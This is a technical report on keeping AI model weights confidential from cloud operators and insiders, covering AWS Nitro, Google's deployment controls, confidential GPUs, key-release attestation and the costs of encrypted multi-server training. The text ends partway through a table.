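AWS's promise of no operator access is broader than its attestation. According to AWSInsider (2024), the company said the promise applies to all Nitro instances, including data that customers send to Trainium chips and GPUs, and announced plans for an encrypted path to Trainium2 and NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs. The attestation document describes the software of a single instance. It has no register set aside for the firmware of the accelerators, which hold most of the weights on a training instance.

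### Google's rules for its own staff

Google's engineers build thousands of programs that run on the same fleet, and some of those programs have to read user data. Even if no engineer could log in to the machines, one could still add code that steals data to an ordinary program. Google therefore controls how programs get into production.

Google uses a system called Binary Authorization for Borg. Borg is the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centers. Before a job starts, Binary Authorization checks it against a policy for that service. A typical policy requires that someone other than the author reviewed the code and that Google's central build system built the program from that code. The build system signs a record, known as provenance, of the source code and build steps behind each program. A modified version that an engineer compiles on a laptop has no such record,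 so the job doesn't start.

Google allows an override in emergencies, when waiting for a review could prolong an outage. The engineer has to give a reason, and the system notifies the security team and the team that owns the service. Nitro's design, as NCC described it, has no emergency bypass. Google's approach is more practical for a company running many services, but it relies on somebody reading the notification and acting on it in time.

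Approved programs also need day-to-day administration, and a single command can expose as much data as a malicious program. Google requires a second person to approve sensitive actions. Its engineers often send such commands through an intermediary program, which checks each command, waits for approval, then runs and logs it without giving the engineer a general login to the machine.

A second approval helps most when the two approvers decide independently. If one engineer in a hundred would approve a harmful request, requiring two independent approvals would let through one such request in ten thousand. If both engineers are following the same manager's instruction, the second approval adds almost no protection. Approvers who are busy or don't understand the command also weaken the rule, though less severely.

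#### How measured boot enforces the rules

All of these rules run as software, which someone with control of a machine could replace. For example, a Google administrator could install a modified operating system on one server that accepts jobs without checking their provenance and runs commands without a second approval. A rule that exists only in a central service can't stop what happens on that server.

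Measured boot closes this route. The administrator has full control of the server, but it contains nothing worth taking, because the modified system can't unlock the machine's credential and so gets no jobs or traffic from other machines.

To get the modified system accepted, the administrator would have to add its measurement to the approved list. That means submitting the change for review, having the build system produce the image, and getting the new version into the records that the credential service checks. The review rules limit what can join the list, and measured boot restricts each machine to what is on it. Both are needed because one administrator could ignore the reviews on any server within reach if there were no measured boot, and measured boot would enforce whatever a single person had signed if there were no reviews.

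Together, these controls make it hard for one employee or a few to access the weights of a model that Google is training. They don't constrain Google's management, which can direct the reviewers and change the policies.

### Letting outsiders inspect the claims

A hash alone doesn't show what firmware does, so the Open Compute Project runs a review program called S.A.F.E. (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement), launched in 2023 with support from Microsoft and Google. A device maker hires a security company from an approved list and gives it the firmware's source code. The reviewers report any problems to the maker, which can fix them before release. They then publish a short signed report with the firmware's version, its hash and any remaining vulnerabilities.

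The hash makes this more useful than an ordinary audit because a verifier can take the measurement a NIC returns during attestation and look for a S.A.F.E. report on that exact firmware. The maker keeps its source code private, and customers don't each have to commission their own review.

Each report covers only one release, so the next release needs at least a review of what changed. The device maker also pays the reviewers, who look mainly for accidental flaws and may well miss a back door that a skilled engineer has disguised as a mistake. Most importantly, S.A.F.E. covers device firmware. An operator's kernel, hypervisor and administrative tools usually get no such public report, although the method would suit them. If a weight owner's verifier accepted only images with an independent report, the operator in the maintenance example would have had to show its memory-reading tool to an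 outside reviewer.

Azure confidential ledger, which protects Microsoft's records of chip identities, addresses the risk that an operator could rewrite its own records. The ledger's software runs in TEEs on several servers, so an administrator of one server can't edit its data undetected. It combines the entries into a tree of hashes and issues a signed receipt for each entry. Changing an old entry would change the hashes above it, so its receipt would no longer match.

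If a supplier registers 1,000 chips in March, someone introducing a counterfeit in June can still try to add a record for it, but they can't make that record look like part of the March delivery if somebody has kept the March receipts. Suppliers are well placed to keep them. Microsoft describes this as a check for itself and its suppliers, and gives tenants no role in it.

The ledger also covers only hardware identities, not what Microsoft's software does with a customer's data. A similar ledger of signed images and policies that issued receipts to the weight owner would provide the kind of tamper-evident log the Confidential Computing Consortium calls for.

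### Whether this counts as confidential computing

AWS says the most important purpose of confidential computing is to protect customers' code and data from the cloud operator. Its definition also includes letting customers isolate data from their own staff or from partners they don't fully trust. Nitro meets this definition, and AWS says the protection is always on and requires no changes to customers' code. AWS has also written the restrictions on operator access into its service terms, so violating them would be a breach of contract.

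In the talk *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, AWS vice president Wilson (2026) argued that confidential computing "fundamentally requires trust" and that engineers have to show the trust is justified. This is fair, since a customer who relies on a TEE from Intel or AMD also trusts the company that designs the hardware and signs its firmware. AWS can offer published designs, an outside review and a machine-checked proof, which is more than many vendors provide.

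Security researchers usually set a stricter test, under which the customer shouldn't have to trust the cloud provider at all. Nitro fails that test. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024), a security company's notes for developers who use AWS's isolated environments, treats the Nitro hypervisor as a component that developers must assume is correct and not malicious. A weight owner worried about AWS can't take that assumption for granted.

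Protection against theft also depends on how many companies would have to cooperate in it. When a chipmaker signs the attestation and a separate cloud company runs the servers, the chipmaker has no access to the machines and the cloud company can't forge the chipmaker's signature. On Nitro, AWS does both jobs. This separation is harder to achieve with Trainium because Amazon's subsidiary Annapurna Labs designs the chips, so even an attestation signed by the chipmaker would come from Amazon.

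Nitro puts AWS in a better position to resist a court order than an operator whose staff can already read memory. If the design works as described, AWS has no existing tool that could extract a customer's weights. A court would have to order AWS to write, sign and install one, and the Apple case left unsettled whether a court can do that.

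## What confidential computing changes on one server or rack

On a Nitro server, AWS's hypervisor protects the customer's memory and signs the attestation document. Confidential computing moves these jobs into chips that other companies make. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that the host's software never holds, and signs attestation evidence with a key that Intel or AMD has certified. Recent NVIDIA GPUs have a protected mode and produce their own evidence. The owner of the model weights can withhold the key to them until both kinds of evidence pass verification.

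### From an empty virtual machine to readable weights

The host still creates the virtual machine and assigns it memory and GPUs. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that the processor gives each confidential virtual machine its own temporary key. The memory controller encrypts whatever the machine writes to its private memory and decrypts it when the machine reads it back. Intel's version, TDX, also detects tampering, such as attempts to restore old memory contents. AMD's counterpart is SEV-SNP.

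The processor measures the virtual machine's software at launch and signs a report of the result. A chain of certificates links the signature to the processor's maker.

The GPU needs separate protection because it has to hold the weights unencrypted to compute on them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes the weights as encrypted in GPU memory too, but Gu and colleagues, who studied NVIDIA's H100, say that data there must be in plaintext while the GPU works on it. They say the GPU protects its memory by refusing outside access, and that the memory chips are hard to probe because they sit in the same package as the GPU.

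A GPU enters its protected mode only after a reset. The driver inside the virtual machine then opens a session with it over SPDM, the protocol that verifiers also use to query NICs. The driver and the GPU establish a shared secret and derive session keys from it. These keys protect commands and data crossing the PCIe bus, where the host could otherwise intercept them. One of the GPU's internal processors also verifies NVIDIA's signature on the GPU's main firmware before launching it.

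The GPU can now sign its own report. The signing key traces back to a unique identity key that NVIDIA burns into each GPU's fuses during manufacturing.

Up to this point, any existing weights are still encrypted on disk, and a key-release service holds the key. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how the last step works in Weight Custody Manifest, a standard that the confidential computing company OPAQUE released in September 2026.

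1. The virtual machine asks the key-release service for a challenge that it can use only once.
2. The processor and, if the policy requires it, the GPU produce signed evidence. This evidence ties together the challenge, the measurement of the running software and a transport key that belongs to this particular launch.
3. The service checks the signatures and certificates, looks for revoked certificates, and confirms that the evidence is fresh.
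4. If everything matches the weight owner's conditions, the service encrypts the key to the weights so that only this virtual machine can open it. Otherwise it sends no key.

The transport key protects replies from the host, which carries all these messages and can copy them. The host cannot decrypt a copied reply because the private key stays in the virtual machine's encrypted memory.

OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers at Azure and Google Cloud. The public demonstration is much weaker evidence because it runs in one ordinary Python process, uses synthetic reports, and skips the cryptographic check of the GPU.

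These procedures mostly concern finished models. A training run that starts from scratch has no weights to decrypt, so its first key would encrypt the checkpoints. The service would release the same key whenever the run resumed after a failure. Because the training software encrypts each checkpoint inside the virtual machine, the operator's storage systems would receive only ciphertext.

### The same steps in a fleet program

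Both kinds of attestation use signed measurements, fresh challenges and certificates, but they differ in who controls each step and what the host can do afterward.

| Question | Fleet integrity program | Confidential virtual machine with GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Who stands behind the root key? | The operator, as with Google's Titan and Microsoft's Cerberus | Intel or AMD for the processor, NVIDIA for the GPU |
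| What does the evidence cover? | The host's firmware and kernel, and components such as NICs | The virtual machine's software and the chips' own firmware |
| Who sets the reference values? | The operator | The weight owner for its software, the chipmakers for their firmware |
| Who verifies the evidence? | The operator's scheduler or attestation service | The weight owner, or a verifier it chooses |
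| What does a failure withhold? | Jobs, user data and credentials | The key to the weights |
| Can the host read the workload's memory after a pass? | Yes | No, unless the protection has a flaw |

A server that fails the fleet check goes out of service until someone repairs it. If a server fails the confidential check, the operator can still use it for other work, but the weights stay encrypted. The two checks can operate side by side partly because a failed confidential check takes away nothing the operator needs to run its fleet.

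NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* divides responsibilities similarly for companies that deploy a model on someone else's machines. The model's owner defines the approved measurements and the conditions for releasing the key. A separate key-release authority holds the reference values and enforces the policy. The platform operator manages the host, its firmware, networking and storage, but NVIDIA doesn't trust the operator with model keys, unencrypted weights or decrypted memory. The operator remains responsible for availability, since it can always cut the power or refuse to start the virtual machine.

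### Why the maintenance image no longer works

The operator could still boot its servers into the maintenance image, which includes a tool for copying host memory, and the fleet check would still pass. The weight owner's verifier might not detect the change, because its evidence doesn't cover the host's kernel. But the tool could copy only ciphertext from the virtual machine's private memory. It could also copy the buffers that carry data to the GPU, because they lie outside that private memory, but their contents are encrypted under the session keys.

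The operator might instead add the tool to the virtual machine's image. That changes the image's measurement, so the key-release service doesn't send the key. The service also withholds the key if the operator leaves the GPU in its ordinary mode and the policy requires a report from a protected GPU. The host can also detach the GPU after the key release and attach another one. The replacement doesn't have the session keys, so it can't decrypt traffic meant for the original.

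In protected mode, NVIDIA turns off GPU profiling and precise timers because they could leak information about protected data. A GPU debug mode restores some of this access, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance* used it to trace where time went. A release policy for real weights should reject a GPU in that mode. The weight owner's own engineers use profilers to find slow parts of a training program, so they would have to do most of that tuning on unprotected machines with weights that don't matter.

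### The trust that remains

The weight owner still has to trust the chipmakers. NVIDIA has published parts of its driver and attestation software, but Gu and colleagues found that most components of GPU confidential computing are closed. To learn how the H100's protection works, they intercepted messages between the driver and the GPU and compared them with NVIDIA's patents. They couldn't determine which of two internal processors sets up the protected mode. They also found that data moves between the CPU and GPU along several paths with different formats and protections, partly to keep older software working, which creates more opportunities for mistakes. They reported their security findings to NVIDIA.

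A flaw in the processor's protection can also expose the GPU, because the driver in the virtual machine configures the GPU and holds the session keys. Researchers have found several flaws in both SEV-SNP and TDX, and AMD and Intel fix them with new firmware and microcode. The release policy therefore has to require recent versions, and someone has to raise the minimum when a new flaw appears. A chipmaker could also sign malicious firmware, though it would normally need the operator's cooperation to steal weights that way. Gu and colleagues exclude sophisticated physical attacks from the system's threat model, and NVIDIA excludes physical attacks in general.

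The chips protect whatever software runs in the virtual machine, including bad software. NVIDIA says its confidential computing doesn't solve the problems of a malicious image, vulnerable code or an application that logs its own data. A training image contains a lot of code, from GPU drivers to data loaders, and any of it could send weights out through a permitted network connection. If the image lets engineers log in, they can read the weights from inside. For deployments that need high assurance, NVIDIA suggests source review, outside audits or reproducible builds, which let anyone confirm that a given source produces a given image.

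When a lab rents its servers, the lab supplies the guest image and another company supplies the host software, so the operator can't change both. A company that trains on its own fleet writes both, and its administrators could approve a memory-reading tool in either the guest or the host image. Confidential computing then helps only if people outside the administrators' control review the guest image and decide which measurements receive the key. These reviewers do have less software to check, because they can concentrate on the guest image and the chips' firmware and leave out the many programs that run on the host.

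A dishonest administrator of the key-release service could defeat this protection without touching a server, by adding another image to the policy or, if the service's hardware allows it, copying the key. A weight owner that relies on a key service controlled by the operator therefore loses much of the protection the chips provide. NVIDIA recommends that the key-release authority have no administrative access to the host or the virtual machine by default, and that the company supplying the confidential computing software hold no production model keys unless it also runs that authority.

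### Which NVIDIA servers offer it

NVIDIA introduced GPU confidential computing with the Hopper generation, initially for one GPU at a time. A later mode for eight-GPU Hopper servers, Protected PCIe, brings all eight GPUs and four switches under one confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA left NVLink, the fast connection between the GPUs, unencrypted to preserve speed. Anyone who can tap those links could read what training software sends over them.

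Eight-GPU Blackwell servers also encrypt NVLink. According to NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* list for its confidential container software, every GPU on such a server must be in confidential mode and belong to the same virtual machine. A single tenant therefore has to use the whole server, which suits large-scale training.

NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 NVL72 racks each connect 72 Blackwell GPUs and use NVIDIA's own Grace processors. NVIDIA lists confidential computing as unavailable on Grace, so these racks have no processor that can host the confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA also says that many of today's largest AI deployments run on Blackwell NVL72 racks. Labs that use them would need different machines for protected training.

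In October 2026 NVIDIA added an option called Confidential Bare Metal. 新浪网's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a Chinese news article, describes it as a way for frontier model developers to run sensitive workloads on dedicated servers in other companies' clouds. NVIDIA says that the developer operates and verifies the environment and that the infrastructure provider stays outside the trust boundary. The developer takes over part of the operator's role, while the provider keeps physical control of the machine. The option does little to restrain the developer's own administrators, who now manage the host as well as the training software.

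### What it costs in speed

Measurements of Blackwell's confidential mode are recent. Tinfoil (2026), a company that serves AI models from TEEs, published some in June 2026. When it looked for earlier work, it found only measurements of the older Hopper chips, nearly all on a single GPU.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance* reports inference and training tests on one server with two Intel Xeon 6767P processors and eight B200 GPUs. Each workload ran on the same GPUs and disks with protection on and off. In the table, a dense model uses all its parameters for every token, and a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them.

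| Workload | GPUs | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, Qwen3-8B, unmodified serving software | 1 | 34 to 39% less output |
| Inference, Qwen2.5-72B, patched serving software | 1 | About 1% in typical tests |
| Inference, MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), patched | 4 | 1.5% less output |
| Same model and software | 8 | About 3% less output |
| Training, dense model of 41 billion parameters, 16-bit | 8 | 13% longer steps (13.95 to 15.8 seconds) |
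| Training, same model, 8-bit | 8 | 24% longer steps (14.5 to 18.0 seconds) |
| Training, mixture-of-experts model of about 43 billion parameters | 8 | 11% longer steps (2.16 to 2.40 seconds) |

Confidential computing hardly slows the arithmetic inside the GPU. Phala's *TEE is Really Fast on Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) reports the same for the newer B300, where matrix multiplication ran at 99.8 percent of its normal speed. The slowdown occurs when data or commands enter or leave a GPU.

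Each submission of work from the CPU to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. A small model running in the serving program vLLM needed about 185 submissions for each step of text generation, so each step should take about 2.2 milliseconds longer (185 × 12 microseconds). The measured increase was 2.28 milliseconds, on top of the usual 4.5. Programs can avoid most of this delay by bundling many commands into one submission.

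The 34 to 39 percent loss has another cause. Normally, the unmodified software copies each new token back to the processor while the GPU starts on the next one. In confidential mode, the program has to wait for that copy, so the GPU sits idle. A patch that hands the copying to a separate worker restores the overlap. Customers may be able to move models into confidential mode without changing code, as NVIDIA advertises, but unchanged serving software can be much slower.

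Software can't remove the training overhead as easily. Nearly all of it comes from encrypted NVLink traffic, because the GPUs exchange results at every step. In tests on four B200s, the operations that combine results across GPUs lost about 10 percent of their bandwidth, and small writes from one GPU to another took about four times as long. If a 13 percent overhead held throughout, a 90-day training run would take about 102 days. The 8-bit result is harder to generalize from because, even without protection, 8-bit training was slower than 16-bit training on this setup, although engineers usually choose 8-bit for speed.

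Checkpoints are slower to save as well. Protected transfers between GPU and host ran at about 10 GB per second in one test and 3.5 GB per second in another. At those speeds, copying 170 GB of checkpoint data from each GPU would take between 17 and 49 seconds, compared with about three seconds over an unprotected link at the measured 51.6 GB per second. This delay is tolerable once an hour, but slower transfers would be a serious burden for training programs that keep optimizer values in host memory and fetch them at every step.

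NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* also reports that protected workloads reach up to 98 percent of normal performance, which is close to the better inference results in the table but optimistic for training. NVIDIA, Tinfoil and Phala all sell confidential computing, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance* comes from staff at Confidential.ai. That paper's tests assumed the system was secure. They excluded attestation time, startup time and all traffic between servers, so the training figures apply to a single machine.

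### Vera Rubin NVL72

NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 is a rack with 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera processors. VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA announced confidential computing for the whole rack at CES in January 2026. Unlike Grace, the Vera processor supports confidential computing. According to NVIDIA, the rack forms a single trusted execution environment and encrypts the connections between GPUs, between processors and GPUs, and to other devices.

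With a protected area of this size, a weight owner could keep the trillion-parameter model discussed earlier inside one boundary. Its working weights and training state take up 14 TB, and the rack's GPUs have 20.7 TB of memory. The same model would need ten servers with eight B200 GPUs each, because each GPU has about 183 GB of usable memory.

The rack also supports TDISP, a standard for attaching a device directly to a confidential virtual machine. On the Blackwell server in the speed tests, data for the GPU had to pass through shared buffers, where software on the processor encrypted it. With TDISP, the device can reach the virtual machine's memory over a link that the hardware encrypts. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance*, this should reduce the overhead of moving data, but the paper's test machine didn't support the standard.

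Attestation gets harder as the number of chips grows. The verifier has to check 72 GPUs, 36 processors and the NVLink switches, and NVIDIA supplies the reference measurements for its hardware and firmware. At a June conference on confidential computing, two NVIDIA engineers, Nertney and Gilson (2026), listed binding separate components into one trusted system among the problems the industry still has to solve, because an attacker might otherwise relay messages or substitute parts. As with a NIC moved to another machine, every signature would still be valid if an operator forwarded the challenges for a GPU it can tamper with to a sound GPU in another rack. The verifier therefore also needs evidence that the chips that answered are connected to each other.

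The hardware has shipped. NVIDIA (2026) said in May that the platform was entering full production, with shipments from the fall, and warned that it would offer many of the features it described only "when-and-if-available". Patrizio (2026), in *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services*, reports that the AI company Cognition brought up a cluster at the cloud provider CoreWeave in early September. Cognition measured up to 4.8 times the inference throughput of a GB200 rack. That figure compares two generations of hardware and does not measure how much turning protection on reduces performance.

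There is less evidence for the rack's confidential mode. NVIDIA now lists Rubin among the platforms that support confidential computing and promises "near-native performance" for the whole rack. But its product page for the rack gives no speeds with protection on, and nobody appears to have published an independent test. According to NVIDIA, eleven cloud providers, including Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave, were adopting NVIDIA Confidential Computing in May. They may have been adopting it on the older eight-GPU servers, so this doesn't establish that a tenant can rent a protected Rubin rack.

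### TPUs and Trainium

Google and Amazon both rent out accelerators of their own design, which many labs use instead of NVIDIA GPUs or alongside them. There is little public information about Google's chips, the TPUs. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, an essay by elsiejang1 that was online by April 2026, states that TPUs "do not yet support" confidential computing. Google's confidential virtual machines protect the CPU's memory, but a TPU would still need to block the host's access to the weights in the TPU's own memory.

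Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to close this gap. The accelerator can have its own isolation, encryption and attestation, as NVIDIA's GPUs do. Alternatively, engineers can extend a TEE on the processor to include an ordinary accelerator. The second approach works with chips that have no protected mode, but the accelerator can't prove its own state, and the weight owner has to trust whatever connects it to the processor.

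Amazon's Trainium is further along than the TPU in one respect, because tenants can attest the software on a Trn2 instance before releasing a key to it. But only AWS signs that evidence, and it doesn't cover the accelerators' firmware. By contrast, NVIDIA's GPUs give the tenant of a rented server a report signed by a company other than the operator.

A protected mode wouldn't change this by itself, because Google and Amazon would be certifying their own chips. An outside company could help by holding the root keys or auditing the firmware. For now, the choice of chip limits what a lab can protect. As elsiejang1 notes, Anthropic trains and deploys its models on Trainium, TPUs and NVIDIA GPUs, and weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data center that runs them.

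## Extending the protection to thousands of connected machines

A Vera Rubin rack has enough memory for the whole trillion-parameter model, but a large training run uses many racks, or thousands of servers, to finish in months. Weights and gradients travel between these machines at every step. An operator that can read them on one machine or on the network doesn't need access to the other machines.

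### What one unprotected server receives

Training software has to split a model that is too large for one server. Under fully sharded data parallelism, a common method, each server permanently stores only a slice of every layer. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* that the servers must gather the full parameters before the forward pass, which runs examples through the model, and again before the backward pass, which computes the gradients. The servers typically gather one layer at a time and discard the full copy after using it.

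Suppose 1,000 servers train the trillion-parameter model this way, and the operator has left confidential mode off on one of them. During one forward pass, that server receives nearly all of the 2 TB of working weights, because it needs every layer in turn. Eight network links of 400 gigabits per second can together carry 400 GB per second, so they can transfer the whole model in about 5 seconds.

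The operator wouldn't have to record at that speed. A tool could copy a few layers at each training step until it had them all. The weights would change slightly between steps, but a copy assembled over a few dozen steps would probably still work well.

Pipeline parallelism exposes less of the model to each server because it assigns each group of servers a block of consecutive layers, and each group passes its intermediate results to the next. With 16 equal stages, one server handles about a sixteenth of the weights, or 125 GB. The operator would need an unprotected server in every stage to get the whole model at once. It could also collect the model piece by piece by moving one unprotected server to a different stage each time the run restarts.

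Small gaps in coverage matter at this scale. If each of the 1,000 servers independently had a 0.1 percent chance of running without protection, the chance of at least one exposed server would be 63 percent. A fleet program can find a bad machine after a few hours and take it out of service, but a confidential cluster has to exclude that machine before it receives any weights.

The cluster therefore has five needs that go beyond checking individual machines. Fleet programs already supply part of each.

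| Need | What a fleet program supplies | What must change |
|---|---|---|
| A membership list that the weight owner controls | Device identities, expected measurements and revocation lists | The weight owner signs the list, so the operator can't add a machine alone |
| Keys that only attested members hold | Certificates by which approved machines recognize each other | The certificate issuer is outside the operator's control, and private keys stay inside TEEs |
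| Encrypted links between accelerators | Checks on NICs, and encryption on many links | Encryption starts in the accelerator, or the NIC joins the trusted boundary |
| Checkpoints that the operator can't read | Encrypted storage and key management | Members encrypt checkpoints inside the TEE, under keys the operator lacks |
| Logs and debugging that don't leak weights | Monitoring, crash reports and remote repair tools | The weight owner limits what leaves, and only it can open crash reports |

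### Deciding which machines belong

In an ordinary fleet, the operator's job scheduler challenges a machine before giving it work, and the operator's records determine which machines pass. In a confidential cluster, the scheduler can still propose machines, because it tracks which are free and working, but software that the weight owner controls has to make the final decision.

The weight owner could admit any server whose chips are genuine and whose measurements match. This makes replacements easy, but it also lets the operator bring in a server from anywhere, including a workshop. A stricter option is to list the accepted chips in advance, perhaps those in 1,000 servers and 50 spares, using the operator's inventory as a first draft. Large runs lose machines regularly, so in either case the software has to admit replacements without waiting for human approval.

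*SENTRA* (Zarezadeh, Eisoldt and colleagues, 2026) proposes a collective attestation protocol for training in an untrusted cloud. The protocol verifies every participating TEE before any of them may store or process secret data. The system also divides the training data and model parameters into secret shares, pieces that reveal nothing until enough of them are combined. When machines join or leave, the remaining members redistribute the shares. The prototype recovered from a machine's failure in about 8 seconds.

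Zarezadeh and colleagues report an 8.3 percent overhead for running in hardware TEEs, apparently measured against SENTRA's own software-only mode, not ordinary GPU training. Computing on secret shares is slow, and the prototype's peak of 8.89 training samples per second is far below what a frontier run needs. The attestation protocol is more promising than the computing method because it checks all members before releasing any secrets, which would also work for a cluster of confidential GPUs.

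A machine that passes attestation at the start may stop being acceptable later. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that rents out GPU servers belonging to anonymous providers. Each server must attest again about every 72 minutes with a fresh nonce. The server includes NVIDIA's GPU report in the data that the Intel processor signs, so the verifier receives one piece of evidence for the whole machine.

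With checks 72 minutes apart, a bad server admitted just after one check could receive the model more than 800 times before the next, at 5 seconds per pass. But an operator can't quietly turn off protection on a GPU already in the cluster, because doing so requires a reset, which ends the GPU's encrypted sessions. Repeated checks are more useful for removing servers after someone discovers a flaw in their firmware.

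Patidar and colleagues' service also ties each virtual machine to the network address it first attested from. This makes it harder for a provider to copy the machine and run it elsewhere. It would do little against a data center operator, because the operator assigns its own addresses.

NVIDIA is working on the same problem. In the abstract of their June 2026 talk, Nertney and Gilson mention a "multi-node solution" for confidential computing but don't describe its design. They also mention inconsistent implementations across the industry and gaps in the standards for attestation policies, which suggests that a weight owner with hardware from several suppliers would have to write separate rules for each.

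### Keys for attested members only

Google's machines check each other's certificates before exchanging traffic, and each machine can use its certificate only after an approved boot. A confidential cluster can copy this arrangement if the weight owner controls the certificate authority and the private key stays inside the TEE. In Google's fleet, the host operating system receives the unlocked credential, so an operator that can read host memory can impersonate the machine.

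Several designs do this for Kubernetes, widely used open-source software that runs programs across a cluster. Its control plane decides which programs run on which machines, so in an ordinary cluster, whoever runs the control plane can start a memory-reading tool on any machine.

*C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) assumes that the control plane may be hostile. Its design works in four steps when each server runs as one confidential virtual machine.

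1. The virtual machine sends its attestation evidence, including the GPUs' evidence, to a certificate service that itself runs in a TEE.
2. If the measurements match, the service issues a certificate. Members refuse connections from anything that lacks one.
3. When the control plane asks the machine to start a program, software inside the virtual machine compares the program's hash with a signed list and refuses anything that isn't on it.
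4. The service releases the keys to model weights and other secrets only to workloads that pass attestation.

The control plane can still delay or stop a run, but it can't start the memory-reading tool unless someone adds that tool to the signed list. The weight owner therefore has to hold the key that signs the list.

Other projects draw the boundary differently. Constellation, from Edgeless Systems, puts the control plane inside confidential virtual machines along with everything else. That isn't possible on a managed service where the cloud company runs the control plane. Confidential Containers gives each small group of programs its own virtual machine, and NVIDIA offers a reference architecture based on it. This separation helps when several customers share a server, but it adds less to a large training run, where one customer normally uses all of a server's GPUs. Asad and colleagues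 say that per-program designs have historically suited large single-customer deployments poorly, because engineers had to adapt every workload.

C8s comes from Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing. Its design assumes that whoever physically controls the servers can be trusted. Asad and colleagues list training among the uses of C8s.

If 1,000 servers share one key, the other 999 need a new key whenever one leaves, because the departing server could otherwise still decrypt the group's traffic. Giving each pair of servers its own key avoids this, but 1,000 servers form 499,500 pairs, so each server would probably set up keys only with the servers it exchanges data with.

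### The path between the GPU and the network card

C8s encrypts traffic between members with TLS, the protocol that also protects websites. TLS normally runs as software on the main processor, which would be too slow for most training traffic, so that traffic takes a different path.

*The Life of a Token* (2026) explains that training clusters commonly use remote direct memory access (RDMA). With RDMA, NICs move data directly from one machine's memory to another's, with little work by the processors. GPUDirect RDMA also lets a NIC read and write GPU memory without copying the data through host memory.

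This conflicts with the GPU's protected mode, which exists to stop other devices from reading its memory. That includes the NIC, since the host might control it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports that GPUDirect RDMA doesn't work at all in confidential mode. Data for another server therefore has to take a less direct route.

1. The sending GPU encrypts the data and writes it to a buffer in host memory, outside the virtual machine's private memory.
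2. Software in the virtual machine decrypts the data into private memory.
3. The software encrypts it again, this time for the receiving server, and copies it to a staging buffer. Gu and colleagues describe such buffers as general practice, because devices may not reach private memory.
4. The NIC reads the staging buffer and sends the contents.

The receiving server performs the same steps in reverse, so each block of data is encrypted or decrypted six times. If the GPUs could encrypt data for each other directly, twice would be enough.

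The detour is much slower than the network. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports tests in which only about one processor core at a time could encrypt data for each GPU. One thread moved 10.2 GB per second to the GPU, and 16 threads moved only 5.4. If each of the eight GPUs reached 10 GB per second at the same time, the server could exchange 80 GB per second, a fifth of what its network links can carry. Gathering the trillion-parameter model would then take at least 25 seconds instead of 5.

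#### Admitting the NIC

One remedy is to bring the NIC inside the trusted boundary. TDISP, the standard for attaching devices directly to a confidential virtual machine, can apply to NICs as well as GPUs. The virtual machine would check the NIC's evidence and then let it reach protected memory over an encrypted PCIe connection. NVIDIA's white paper on Hopper and Blackwell describes this kind of direct access as an alternative to the buffers. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* says GPUDirect RDMA should become possible on platforms that support TDISP for both the GPU and the NIC.

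Fleet programs help considerably here because they already record each NIC's identity and expected firmware. The weight owner would need to verify that evidence itself and decide which firmware to accept. It would also have to trust everything the NIC's firmware can do, including anything the NIC's maker adds in later updates.

Adding the NIC to the trusted hardware protects data only as far as the network port. *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (2026) notes that RDMA has no built-in encryption, so the NIC must encrypt data before sending it. Google says its offload processors do this with little overhead, but a weight owner would again depend on the firmware that Google signs.

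RDMA's access rules are another weakness. When a program opens a region of memory to RDMA, it issues a short value called a remote key. *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (2025) explains that anyone with this key and the memory address can read or write the region without logging in again or involving the processor. If the operator obtained a remote key for GPU memory, it might be able to read the weights through an approved NIC. The paper suggests short-lived keys that cover small regions. A confidential cluster should also send remote keys only over encrypted connections between members.

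#### Encrypting in the accelerator

Alternatively, the sending GPU can encrypt data so that only the receiving GPU can decrypt it. The NIC then carries ciphertext, and the weight owner doesn't need to trust the NIC, its firmware or the network switches. This is safer because fewer components could leak the weights. An ordinary fleet check on the NIC would still be useful for reliability.

NVIDIA's current chips don't extend this protection to traffic between servers. NVLink encryption covers only traffic inside a Blackwell server. Software could encrypt traffic between servers on the GPU's general-purpose cores, but that would take time away from training. NVIDIA would also have to let the network card (NIC) read the encrypted data directly from the GPU, because confidential mode currently blocks all direct access.

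### What encrypted training costs

Lee and colleagues studied how encryption between GPUs slows training. NVIDIA hadn't yet released drivers for protected training on several GPUs, so they wrote their own GPU programs to perform the same encryption and authentication. They compared this emulation with an H100 in confidential mode, using a single GPU. The emulated times for two image models were within 16 percent of the real ones, and those for language models differed by 1.3 percent on average.

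They tested six models, from the image classifier ResNet-50 to GPT-2-XL, under ordinary data parallelism, where every GPU has a full copy of the model. The GPUs must add up their gradients at each step, usually by forming a ring and passing pieces of the gradient around it, first to sum them and then to distribute the result. The sender must encrypt every transfer, and the receiver must decrypt it.

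For *n* GPUs, one trip through this process costs each GPU 4 × (*n* − 1) such operations. Training software also divides a large gradient into *k* batches so that it can send some while the GPU calculates the rest, which gives a total of

4 × *k* × (*n* − 1)

ResNet-50 needed five batches, so four GPUs performed 60 operations each per step. GPT-2-XL needed 142, which makes 1,704.

| Emulated setup | Time per training step compared with no protection |
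|---|---|
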